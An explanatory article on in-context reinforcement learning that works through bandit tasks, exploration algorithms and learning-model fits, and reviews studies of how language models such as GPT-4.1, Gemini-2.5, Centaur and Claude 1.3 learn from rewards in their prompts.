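# How language models and trained transformers learn from rewards within a single episode

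## Learning from rewards inside a prompt

In in-context reinforcement learning, a neural network makes better choices in response to the rewards from its earlier ones, without any change to the network itself. Its input contains a record of past choices and rewards, and each new choice depends on that record. The subject combines two older ones, reinforcement learning and in-context learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, normally by updating the network as it gains experience. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its input, with the network left unchanged. Many software agents built on language models now rely on some mixture of the two. The agent attempts a task, receives a score, and tries again with its earlier attempts and scores in its input.

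### How a fixed network can change its behaviour

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. The weights don't change while people use the model. The prompt is the text that the model receives, and it gets longer as a conversation or task goes on.

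Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion to those shares. The weights determine how tokens become queries, keys and values. The shares depend on the tokens, so the network recomputes them for every input.

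Suppose a prompt lists ten presses of two buttons, with the payout after each. When the model chooses the next button, it can attend heavily to the lines with a payout of 1 and pick up which button was pressed in them. Adding an eleventh line changes the mix of information that attention gathers, and therefore the probabilities for the next press. The model's weights stay the same, just as a spreadsheet formula for an average stays the same when someone adds a row.

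Context can also substitute for a change of weights in a more literal sense. *Learning without training* (2025) derives, for a simplified setting with labelled number pairs, that the effect of the whole context exactly equals one step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for correcting weights during training. The underlying result is that context acts like an implicit update to part of a transformer block. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended this result to every position in the input and to later blocks in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and checked it on simple regression tasks. This work doesn't involve rewards, but it helps explain how a network can learn while its weights stay fixed.

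### Labelled examples and rewards

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the term "in-context learning" for what GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, did with worked examples in its prompt. They typically gave it 10 to 100 examples and asked for one more answer. A prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye" for the model to translate. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that learning from such examples is a narrow case. They count almost any use of earlier context to improve later predictions, including following an instruction or working out what a pronoun refers to.

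A reward grades only the answer the model gave, whereas a labelled example contains the correct answer. If the model presses the left button and gets nothing, the result doesn't reveal what reward the right button would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback and contrasts it with full feedback, where the outcomes of the other options are also visible. For example, someone who buys one stock can look up how all the others did that day. A news site gets only bandit feedback when it shows a visitor one headline, because there is no way to observe whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

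The learner's choices determine what data it gets, so it has to balance choosing what looks best so far (exploitation) against choosing in order to gain information (exploration). This problem does not arise with labelled examples. Exploration can lower reward now in order to make better choices possible later.

In the strict sense, in-context reinforcement learning is in-context learning from rewards for the model's own earlier choices, rather than from correct answers shown to it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds the condition that the input must contain evidence the model can use to make its later choices fit the task better. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes imitation of demonstrations.

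Some networks, unlike general-purpose language models, are built to learn from rewards in their input. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network by reward on many tasks so that it learns each new task from its input alone. Algorithm distillation achieves a similar result by training a transformer to predict the actions in other agents' learning histories. Here, "episode" means one continuous run of a task whose history stays in the model's input. This definition matters when comparing systems, because some trained agents keep several separate attempts in a single input.

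### The two-armed bandit

The standard test of learning from rewards is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards and sees only the chosen arm's reward. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the basic version, each arm's average reward stays fixed, so the player's choices don't change the rewards the arms give later. Almost all of the difficulty is therefore in balancing exploration and exploitation.

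A player chooses repeatedly between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is 0. The player doesn't know these probabilities. The player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average reward so far.

| Round | Button | Payout | Left's average | Right's average | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
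| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Regret is the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Slivkins defines it through the arms' true averages:

regret = (number of rounds × best arm's average) − (sum of the averages of the arms chosen)

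Over these six rounds that is 6 × 0.7 − (0.7 + 5 × 0.4) = 4.2 − 2.7 = 1.5. Each press of the right button adds 0.3, whether or not it produced a reward. The formula uses average rewards instead of the 2 the player actually collected, so it leaves out the luck of individual presses and is a fairer measure of the choices. The player can't compute it, because only the experimenter knows the averages.

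### Greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

The table uses the greedy rule, which always chooses the button with the best average reward so far. Here it will keep choosing right, the worse button, forever. Left's average is 0, and only another press of left could raise it. Right has given a reward at least once, so its average can never fall to 0. After 100 rounds the regret would be 99 × 0.3 = 29.7, and it would keep growing by 0.3 per round.

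The bad start, a 0 from left followed by a 1 from right, has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so it happens in about one run in eight. It causes trouble because greedy choice keeps pressing an arm it overestimates, which corrects the estimate, but stops pressing an arm it underestimates, so that error remains.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes this one-sample case as the classic example. A longer trial period does not eliminate the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves general results on the failure of greedy choice. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), the probability of failure with n initial samples of each arm shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/√n, so taking a hundred times as many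 samples reduces this lower bound only tenfold.

Upper confidence bound, or UCB, adds a bonus for ignorance. Each arm gets an index,

index = average reward so far + √(C / n),

where n counts the times the player has tried that arm and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. UCB picks the arm with the highest index. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used C = 1 in their comparisons with language models. With that setting UCB would make the same first four choices as in the table. Then left's index is 0 + √1 = 1, right's is 0.33 + √(1/3) ≈ 0.91, and in round 5 UCB goes back to left.

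In the version of UCB that Slivkins analyses, C is 2 log T for a task of T rounds, which is large enough that every arm's true average almost certainly lies within one bonus of its observed average. If UCB picks a worse arm, that arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's index, which in turn is at least the best arm's true average. But an arm's index can exceed its own true average by at most two bonuses. The chosen arm's true average therefore falls short of the best arm's by at most two of the chosen arm's bonuses, and that bonus shrinks with every press. Total regret with K arms then grows at most roughly as √(K × T × log T), so the loss per round approaches zero as T grows, which it does not do under greedy choice.

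Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores by drawing at random from the player's beliefs about each arm's success rate. For payouts of 0 or 1, the belief about each arm is a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates set by two counts. Both counts start at 1, which makes every rate equally likely. A payout of 1 adds one to the first count of the arm pressed, and a payout of 0 adds one to the second. In each round, the player draws one success rate from each arm's curve and presses the arm with the highest draw.

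After four rounds of the example, the counts are (1, 2) for left and (2, 3) for right. A draw from left's curve exceeds a draw from right's with probability 0.4, so Thompson sampling would return to left in round 5 with that probability. This is also the probability that left is the better button, given the starting belief and the four payouts.

Thompson sampling explores more selectively than choosing actions at random. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with 2 successes. Greedy choice would stay with the 600-success action more or less indefinitely. Random exploration would try the 400-success action, which is almost certainly inferior, as often as the barely tested one. Thompson sampling would choose the three actions with probabilities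 of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The tutorial also reports ten thousand simulations of a task with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Over a thousand rounds, the average loss per round approached zero under Thompson sampling but persisted under greedy choice.

### Improvement, its cause and its form

When a language model gets more reward as its prompt grows, one can claim that its choices improve, that the rewards cause the improvement, or that the process resembles a known learning rule. People often conflate these claims, but each needs different evidence.

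Improvement is the easy one to establish. It takes a comparison with chance, or with the same model given no history.

To show that the rewards cause the improvement, researchers have to alter them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), using two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game. Qwen-3.5-9B attempted the same task repeatedly, with up to ten earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. It did clearly better with this history than without it, even when the scores were random, missing, or reversed so that the best attempts were marked as the worst.

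Kwon and colleagues then held the earlier attempts fixed and tested six models on programming problems: three open models of 4 to 9 billion weights, plus GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Of 360 pairs of model and problem, 147 did better with a history of attempts than without one. In only 14 of those 147 did true scores beat both random and flipped scores, a strict count because ties counted against the rewards. The rewards still had some effect in Qwen-3.5-9B, where a high score made an attempt somewhat more likely to recur and a low score made it somewhat less likely. The largest shift was about 14 per cent of the effect of showing the attempt at all. The study did not test models above 100 billion weights.

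This result doesn't carry over directly to bandits. An old attempt at a program contains useful code whatever its score, but a list of button presses without payouts doesn't show which button is better. If the experimenter shuffles the buttons between runs, a model can reliably beat chance only by using the rewards, which is much of the bandit's appeal as a test. This guarantee weakens when the options have meaningful names, because the model can then guess from the names.

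Showing that a network's choices resemble a particular learning rule is harder still, because greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling can earn similar totals on a short, easy task. Researchers therefore look at the sequence of individual choices and ask which rule would have produced it. A common candidate is the Rescorla-Wagner model from psychology, which moves an expected value toward each outcome by a fixed fraction of the difference between the two. Even a close fit describes only the network's behaviour and doesn't show how it computes its choices. Moeini and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm internally. For some early trained agents, they mention another explanation, that the network identifies which of its training tasks the new one resembles and acts accordingly. Brown and colleagues similarly left open whether GPT-3 learns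 new tasks from worked examples or recognises tasks from its training. A network trained on thousands of two-button tasks might use a few payouts only to identify which task it has been given, and the Rescorla-Wagner model could still fit its choices well.

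## Running a bandit task in text and fitting a learning model to the choices

A bandit task in text needs only a short program that writes prompts and keeps score. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a typical setup in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. In the prompt, the model is a space explorer who chooses between Planet X and Planet Y in each round and wants to find as many gold coins as possible. The chance of finding gold on each planet is unknown at the start. The prompt then lists earlier trips, one per line, with the planet and the result (100 gold coins or nothing). It ends with a question about the next trial and the first word of the answer, "Planet", so the model only has to add a letter.

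The program reads that letter and draws a random number to decide whether the planet gives a reward. It then adds a line to the list, which is the model's only record of earlier trials, and sends the whole text to the model again.

Some of the experimenter's smaller decisions affect the results. The sampling temperature sets how randomly the model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. A model may also favour whichever option the prompt names first, so many experimenters shuffle the options' names and order. The experimenter also needs a rule for answers that name neither option. Wang and colleagues counted these as trials without a reward.

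### GPT-3 and CogBench

The method dates from *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022; journal version 2023). Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the horizon task, a psychological test of exploration. In each game, the player sees four payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one or six free choices. What the player learns by trying the less familiar machine is useful only if there are later choices, so a player who explores on purpose does it more in the long games. People do this, but GPT-3 did not. Its average regret was still lower than theirs, at 2.72 against 3.24. GPT-3 also tended to choose the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suspect this is a side effect of training on text, where a recent phrase is likely to recur.

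*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychological experiments, looking most closely at seven well-known models, including GPT-4 and Claude-1. Six of these seven earned more than people in the horizon task, mostly with little exploration. The games are short and players see four payouts before they choose, so choosing the machine that looks better is usually good enough. In a second bandit task, Coda-Forno and colleagues also fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model to the individual choices, as psychologists do with human players.

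### The learning rule and the choice rule

The Rescorla-Wagner model keeps one number for each arm, its expected value. After each trial it updates the value of the chosen arm:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to the value. The value stays the same when α = 0 and becomes the latest reward when α = 1.

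A second rule, called softmax, turns values into choice probabilities. For two arms it is

probability of X = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of X − value of Y)))

where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip. The larger β is, the more strictly choices follow the higher value.

The experimenter sets the sampling temperature but estimates the inverse temperature β from the choices, so β is not the inverse of the sampling temperature. Even at sampling temperature zero, where a language model has no randomness, its fitted β can be low if its choices depend on something that the values leave out, such as the order of the options.

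The table below works through four trials with α = 0.2, β = 5 and both values starting at 0. The first three trials come from Wang and colleagues' example prompt, with gold counted as a reward of 1.

| Trial | Value of X | Value of Y | Probability of X | Choice | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | X | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.73 | X | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.69 | Y | 0 | 0 |
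| 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.69 | X | 1 | 0.84 |

Finding gold on trial 1 raises the value of X by 0.2 × 1, to 0.2. The empty trip on trial 2 lowers it by 0.2 × 0.2, to 0.16. Trial 3 changes nothing, because the player expected nothing from Y and got nothing. After trial 4, the value of X is 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.84 ≈ 0.33, and the probability of choosing X again is 0.84.

### Fitting the model and comparing it with others

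An experiment records the player's choices but not α and β, so fitting means searching for the values of α and β that make those choices most probable. The likelihood measures this as the product of the probabilities the model gave to each choice the player made. For the table, it is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.078, where 0.31 is the probability of Y on trial 3. With α = 0.5 instead of 0.2, the likelihood is 0.080, so four choices provide little evidence for one learning rate over the other.

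An unconstrained search ends at α = 1 and β as large as possible. The value of X jumps to 1 after the first reward, which makes the second choice almost certain, and drops back to 0 after the failure, which makes the last two choices coin flips. The likelihood approaches 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. This estimate is not credible because there is too little data.

One remedy is to pool many runs. Another is to add a prior, which specifies which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. Wang and colleagues used a hierarchical prior. They fitted a separate α and β for each run but assumed that all runs in a condition came from one group, whose typical values are the main result.

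To compare different models, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices) − 2 × ln(highest likelihood)

A lower BIC is better. The first term penalizes extra parameters, which always make it easier to fit the data. For the four choices above, the Rescorla-Wagner model has a BIC of 2 × 1.39 + 4.16 ≈ 6.9. A rule that flips a coin for every choice has no parameters and a likelihood of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so its BIC is about 5.5. The coin-flip rule has the better BIC even though its likelihood is half that of the Rescorla-Wagner model.

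A winning BIC shows only that a model did better than the other candidates. Before interpreting its parameters, researchers should also check that they can recover them, by simulating choices from known parameter values, refitting the model and comparing the estimates with those values. Recovery is often worse than hoped, even with human data. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports a correlation of −0.79 between two fitted exploration parameters in a two-armed bandit, so the task barely distinguished them. Simulations in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* suggest that simpler models are easier to recover, and that separate learning rates for wins and losses may be especially hard to recover.

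### Three language models on two planets

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues reported tests of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, all older than the leading models of December 2026. In one version of the task, planets X and Y both paid out with probability 0.25. In the other, X paid out with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. Each model played each version for 200 runs of 100 trials at each of four combinations of sampling temperature and top-p, a setting that cuts off the least probable tokens. The three models made 480,000 choices in all.

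On the first trial the models almost always went to X, and they rarely switched afterwards. With equal planets, every sequence of choices has the same expected reward, and the models' totals were close to the expected 25. At a sampling temperature of zero, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3 per cent of failures and GPT-4.1 after 9 per cent. A run contains about 75 failures, so 3 per cent is roughly two switches in a hundred trials. One planet received at least 80 per cent of the visits in 97 per cent of DeepSeek's runs, 95 per cent of Gemini-2.5's and 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's. In Wang and colleagues' human comparison data, people split their visits about evenly. Some of the models' runs settled on X and others on Y, so their averages across runs also look fairly balanced.

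With unequal planets and the same strict setting, the models visited the better planet, X, on 95 to 98 per cent of trials. Gemini-2.5 collected 74.2 rewards on average, compared with 75 for always choosing X. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for hardly ever re-checking Y. That seems harsh for this task, because each visit to Y yields half a reward less on average than a visit to X, and when payouts never change there is little to learn from Y after the first few trials. Rigidity would matter more if the payouts could change.

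The unequal version was also easier than it looks because the better planet was always X, the planet the models started with. The study therefore can't show how often they would have found the better planet if it had been Y, or whether they preferred X for its position or its letter.

Rewards did affect the choices. At the strictest setting, Gemini-2.5 chose Y on 39 per cent of trials in the version where X was rewarded a quarter of the time, but on only 2 per cent in the version where X was rewarded three quarters of the time. The first choice was nearly always the same, so the difference must come from the rewards.

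DeepSeek's average of 95 per cent may include a few bad runs. Its margin of error, 3 percentage points over 200 runs, is about what one would expect if 19 runs in 20 stayed on X and the other stayed on Y. A run that stayed on Y would be a suffix failure, in which the player never again chooses the best arm after some point.

Raising the sampling temperature made the models switch more, but the extra switching did not necessarily help. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5's average in the unequal version fell to 50.1 rewards. Most of the loss must have come from visits to the worse planet, since the share of visits to X, the better one, fell to 65 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 per cent of the total and could by themselves remove only about two rewards per run.

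The fitted learning rates were low, ranging from 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and from 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The fit allowed inverse temperatures between 0 and 5, and nearly all of the estimates were above 4.98. The one clear exception was 0.93, for Gemini-2.5 at the loosest setting with unequal planets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so a little early luck leads to a fixed preference.

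### When an estimate sits at its ceiling

An estimate at the edge of its permitted range shows that a value beyond the range would fit the data better. The prior didn't cause this, because it made every typical value between 0 and 5 equally likely. In their results section, Wang and colleagues describe the estimate at the ceiling as a sign of genuine determinism, but near the end of the paper they leave open whether the Rescorla-Wagner model is the wrong one.

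Some arithmetic supports the cautious reading. With equal planets, the value of the planet that a model keeps visiting stays around 0.25, and the value of a planet it has hardly tried stays near 0. At β = 5, softmax then gives the usual planet a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.78. The fitted model would therefore switch on more than one trial in five, whereas DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after about one failure in thirty. Matching them would require a β of around 14, so even with β at its ceiling of 5, the fitted model doesn't reproduce the persistence it is supposed to explain.

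The ceiling on β also affects the estimated learning rate, α. After a first reward the two values differ by α, and the next choice depends on α × β, so a learning rate of 0.2 with β = 5 predicts the same second choice as 0.1 with β = 10. If the ceiling keeps β too low, the fit has to raise α to compensate. This makes the low learning rates hard to compare with those from other studies, such as Coda-Forno and colleagues, who used a different task and fitting method and found mostly high learning rates in older models.

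It's also possible that the models were mostly repeating their previous choices. With equal planets, the rule "repeat the last choice with probability 0.97" would give DeepSeek's choices a higher likelihood than the Rescorla-Wagner model does at its ceiling. Wang and colleagues didn't fit such an alternative, though they propose adding a tendency to repeat in future work. The comparison between the two versions shows that payouts affect choices at some point in a run, but the fit doesn't establish that they do so throughout.

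### One token and no time to think

Wang and colleagues limited each answer to a single token, as did Coda-Forno and colleagues in their main tests. This makes the answers easy to read, but it also prevents the model from writing out any reasoning, such as a tally of the results for each planet, before answering. The results therefore describe immediate answers, while most people who use these models as agents let them reason first.

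Reasoning seems to change how models explore. Zhang (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, distinguishes random exploration, which is noise in the choices, from directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. When models could reason, they mixed the two more like people do, and in a simple task with fixed payouts they showed about as much of each as people did. In more complex tasks with changing payouts, they had trouble matching people's directed exploration, even in some cases where their regret was similar.

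Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separately measured how well a player gathers evidence and how well it uses the evidence it has, two skills that a bandit task mixes together. The player chooses among four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd one out. The presses themselves earn nothing, so this isn't learning from reward in the strict sense.

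A perfect player would succeed in 67.8 per cent of games. People succeeded in about 61 per cent, as did the best models, such as GPT-5 mini. Guiomar and colleagues let eight models reason either briefly or at length. Longer reasoning reduced the losses from poor use of evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the losses from poorly chosen presses by 3.0 points. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its presses almost regardless of what it had seen. Every model lost more from poorly chosen presses than people did. If this carries over to bandits, lifting the one-token limit would mainly help models use past rewards better, and would improve their exploration less.

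### Options valued by comparison with their partners

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not adjust a reward for the alternatives, but a model may treat the same 18 dollars as a good or bad result depending on what else was on offer. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested this with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of 15 and 18 dollars, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36. In the first phase, the model chose between the two machines in each pair five times.

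After every choice, the prompt listed the payouts of both machines, so the model had no need to explore. The prompt didn't record which machine the model had picked. This is in-context learning from outcomes, but it is not in-context reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It still shows how a model weighs the rewards in its prompt.

In the second phase, the machines appeared in all 28 possible pairings, and no new payouts were shown. The interesting cases paired the better-paying machine from a poor pair with the worse-paying machine from a richer pair. For example, the 21-dollar machine pays more than the 18-dollar machine, but it had always appeared next to one paying 24 dollars. GPT-4 Turbo chose the 21-dollar machine only 17 per cent of the time, although the prompt contained every payout it needed. Llama 2 70B chose at chance. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* describes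 a similar bias in people.

Hayes and colleagues then changed the wording. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model chose the machine with the higher payout.

| Wording of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, $21 over $18 | GPT-4 Turbo, $33 over $18 | Llama 2 70B, $21 over $18 | Llama 2 70B, $33 over $18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17 | 90 | 50 | 87 |
| Rate your feelings about each machine first | 30 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
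| Estimate each machine's payout first | 97 | 100 | 80 | 97 |
| Each result says how much more or less it was than the other | 3 | 63 | 13 | 20 |
| Each payout on its own line, without round numbers | 87 | 100 | 50 | 87 |

Spelling out the comparisons in the prompt made the bias much worse. With them, Llama 2 70B chose the 18-dollar machine over the 33-dollar one in 24 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate the payouts first nearly removed the bias. Both models could evidently work out the payouts when asked, so the bias arises when they answer without that step and isn't due to a limit on what they can compute.

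In a second study, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, put the bias into the learning rule. They replaced the reward with a mixture:

subjective reward = (1 − ω) × absolute part + ω × relative part

The absolute part places a payout between 0 and 1 within the range of all payouts so far. The relative part places it within the current pair, so the better machine gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. If payouts run from 15 to 36 dollars, the absolute parts for 18 and 21 dollars are 3/21 ≈ 0.14 and 6/21 ≈ 0.29. If the 18-dollar machine was the better one in its pair and the 21-dollar machine was the worse one in another, the 18-dollar machine gains ω and ranks higher once ω exceeds 0.125. To rank above a 33-dollar machine that was also the worse one in its pair, it would need ω to exceed 0.42.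 A small weight on comparisons can therefore cause mistakes between machines that are close in value without affecting choices between those far apart. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same pattern under neutral wording.

Across five bandit tasks, the fitted ω averaged 0.13 with neutral wording and 0.26 with explicit comparisons. The comparisons raised the models' accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent within the original pairs but lowered it from 77 to 73 per cent in the new pairings.

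Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of the learning model by BIC. Versions with a relative reward component fit best more often in four of the five tasks. The runner-up used purely absolute rewards but still reproduced some of the bias, as long as it had separate learning rates for outcomes that confirm and contradict earlier expectations, so two different assumptions can produce similar choices.

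The same fits are relevant to the results from the two planets. The average inverse temperature in the first phase was about 20, with rewards also ranging from 0 to 1, which suggests that a ceiling of 5 is too low for language models. The fits also included a preference for the machine named first in the prompt, strong enough to give that machine 76 per cent of choices between equally valued machines.

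### Centaur and the reversal test

A model can predict a player's choices one at a time and still play badly on its own. Centaur, the best-known model for predicting human choices, was tested on both prediction and play. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For people not in its training data, Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for specialised cognitive models, including reinforcement learning models. When Centaur played the horizon task on its own, its rewards and directed exploration were similar to people's.

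In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur a harder test, a two-armed bandit in which one arm paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 trials, the payout rates swapped without notice. A player who learns from rewards should change arms within several trials. They first measured how well Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner in this task, and it did better than the original Llama model. Then they had each model play the task 32 times, working from its own record of choices and rewards. Centaur changed over only weakly on average. In some runs it stayed with the old arm to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random throughout. Llama's switching looked much more like the simulated learner's, even though Llama had predicted that learner's choices less well.

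A model can predict a player's choices well but fail to reproduce the player's behavior when it plays by itself. Namazova and colleagues fitted a model that repeats the last choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. Most players repeat their last choice on most trials, so the model predicts them reasonably well. It misses only the trial where the player switches, because that switch is then part of the record it uses to predict the next choice. When the model plays by itself, there is no player's switch to follow, and rewards never lead it to make one.

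Namazova and colleagues also repeated the horizon task. Unlike Binz and colleagues, they found that Centaur did not reproduce the human difference between short and long games. In Guiomar and colleagues' button task, the Centaur models performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Training on human choices made the models better at predicting such choices, but there is little sign here that it made them better at learning from reward.

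### What a good fit shows about the process inside

A fitted model earns more trust if it also plays like the original when it runs on its own. Even then, the Rescorla-Wagner model is open to two readings. One can update the value step by step, or write it as a weighted sum over the past rewards of an arm. Starting from 0, it is

value = α × (latest reward) + α(1 − α) × (the one before) + α(1 − α)² × (the one before that) + …

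With a learning rate of α = 0.2, the weights on an option's past rewards are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, starting from the most recent. A language model has all the results in its prompt, and attention computes weighted sums, so the model could in principle recompute the option's value on every trial without storing an expectation or calculating a prediction error. Its choices would be exactly the same as those of a learner that did both.

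*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) derives an equivalent Rescorla-Wagner form for a Bayesian learner in a two-option task. The beta beliefs used in Thompson sampling illustrate such an equivalence. If the success and failure counts both start at 1, the expected success rate moves toward each new result by one third of the prediction error the first time, then a quarter, then a fifth. This learner tracks its uncertainty, which the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner model does not. Fitting a constant learning rate would hide this difference and give some intermediate value.

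Choices can help identify a Bayesian learner, because its learning rate shrinks, so early results count for more than they would under a constant rate. But they can't show whether the network computes a weighted sum of past results or updates its estimate step by step, because both methods give the same values for every possible history. Only measurements inside the network could distinguish them.

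## Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

The basic Rescorla-Wagner model uses one learning rate for every result. In many bandit experiments with people, a version with two rates predicts choices better, and the fitted rate is higher for better-than-expected results than for worse-than-expected ones. Psychologists call this an optimism bias, or positivity bias. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reported an even larger bias in Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic language model. However, players who learn equally from good and bad results can produce the same fitted rates, for at least two reasons.

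### Two learning rates

The two-rate model updates the value of the chosen arm as follows:

new value = old value + α⁺ × (reward − old value), if the reward is above the old value

new value = old value + α⁻ × (reward − old value), if the reward is below it

When the two rates are equal, this is the ordinary Rescorla-Wagner model. In their first experiment, Schubert and colleagues estimated α⁺ at 0.87 and α⁻ at 0.10.

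In this example, a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and a slot machine's value starts at 0.5. At such rates, one win raises the value by 0.87 × 0.5, to 0.935, and each later loss lowers it by only a tenth of its current value. The table compares this learner with one that uses a rate of 0.3 for all results.

| Results so far | Value with rates 0.87 and 0.10 | Value with a single rate of 0.3 |
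|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Then 1 loss | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 2 losses | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 3 losses | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 4 losses | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 5 losses | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 6 losses | 0.497 | 0.08 |

When the learner's rates are unequal, its value falls below its starting point only after six straight losses. With equal rates one loss is always enough, because a win followed by a loss leaves the value at 0.5 × (1 − α²).

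Unequal rates also distort the long-run estimate. If a machine pays out with probability p, its value drifts toward the level at which the upward and downward steps balance:

long-run value = p × α⁺ / (p × α⁺ + (1 − p) × α⁻)

With learning rates of 0.87 for good outcomes and 0.10 for bad ones, a player's estimate ends up at about 0.74 for a machine that pays out 25 per cent of the time and about 0.96 for one that pays out 75 per cent of the time. A player who stays on a poor machine would therefore keep overrating it.

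### Claude 1.3 at the slot machines

In the first experiment, the prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. In one casino both machines paid out 25 per cent of the time, and in another both paid out 75 per cent of the time. The other two casinos each had one machine of each kind. A win was worth half a dollar. Claude, sampled at a temperature of zero, visited each casino 24 times in random order and saw only the result of the machine it chose.

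Schubert and colleagues ran this task 50 times. Claude's average regret fell from 0.09 on the first trial to 0.05 on the last. They fitted each run with one learning rate and with two, and converted the BIC scores into a probability that each version was better. The probability for the two-rate version averaged 0.93.

The second experiment added the result of the unchosen machine in half of its 16 blocks. Each block had one pair of machines and 40 visits, and Claude made the choice on half of the visits. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. The two machines' chances of winning were 90 and 60 per cent in half of the blocks, and 40 and 10 per cent in the rest. Claude's final regret was 0.02 in the blocks that showed both results, compared with 0.07 in the blocks that showed only one.

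When both results were visible, the fit used four learning rates, two for the chosen machine and two for the unchosen one. For the chosen machine, the rate was again higher for better-than-expected results. For the unchosen machine, it was higher for worse-than-expected results. In both cases the higher rate applied to results that supported the player's choice, since a loss on the unchosen machine also supports that choice. Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias. Schubert and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version, with one rate for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it. It did better than the four-rate version, with a probability of 0.92.

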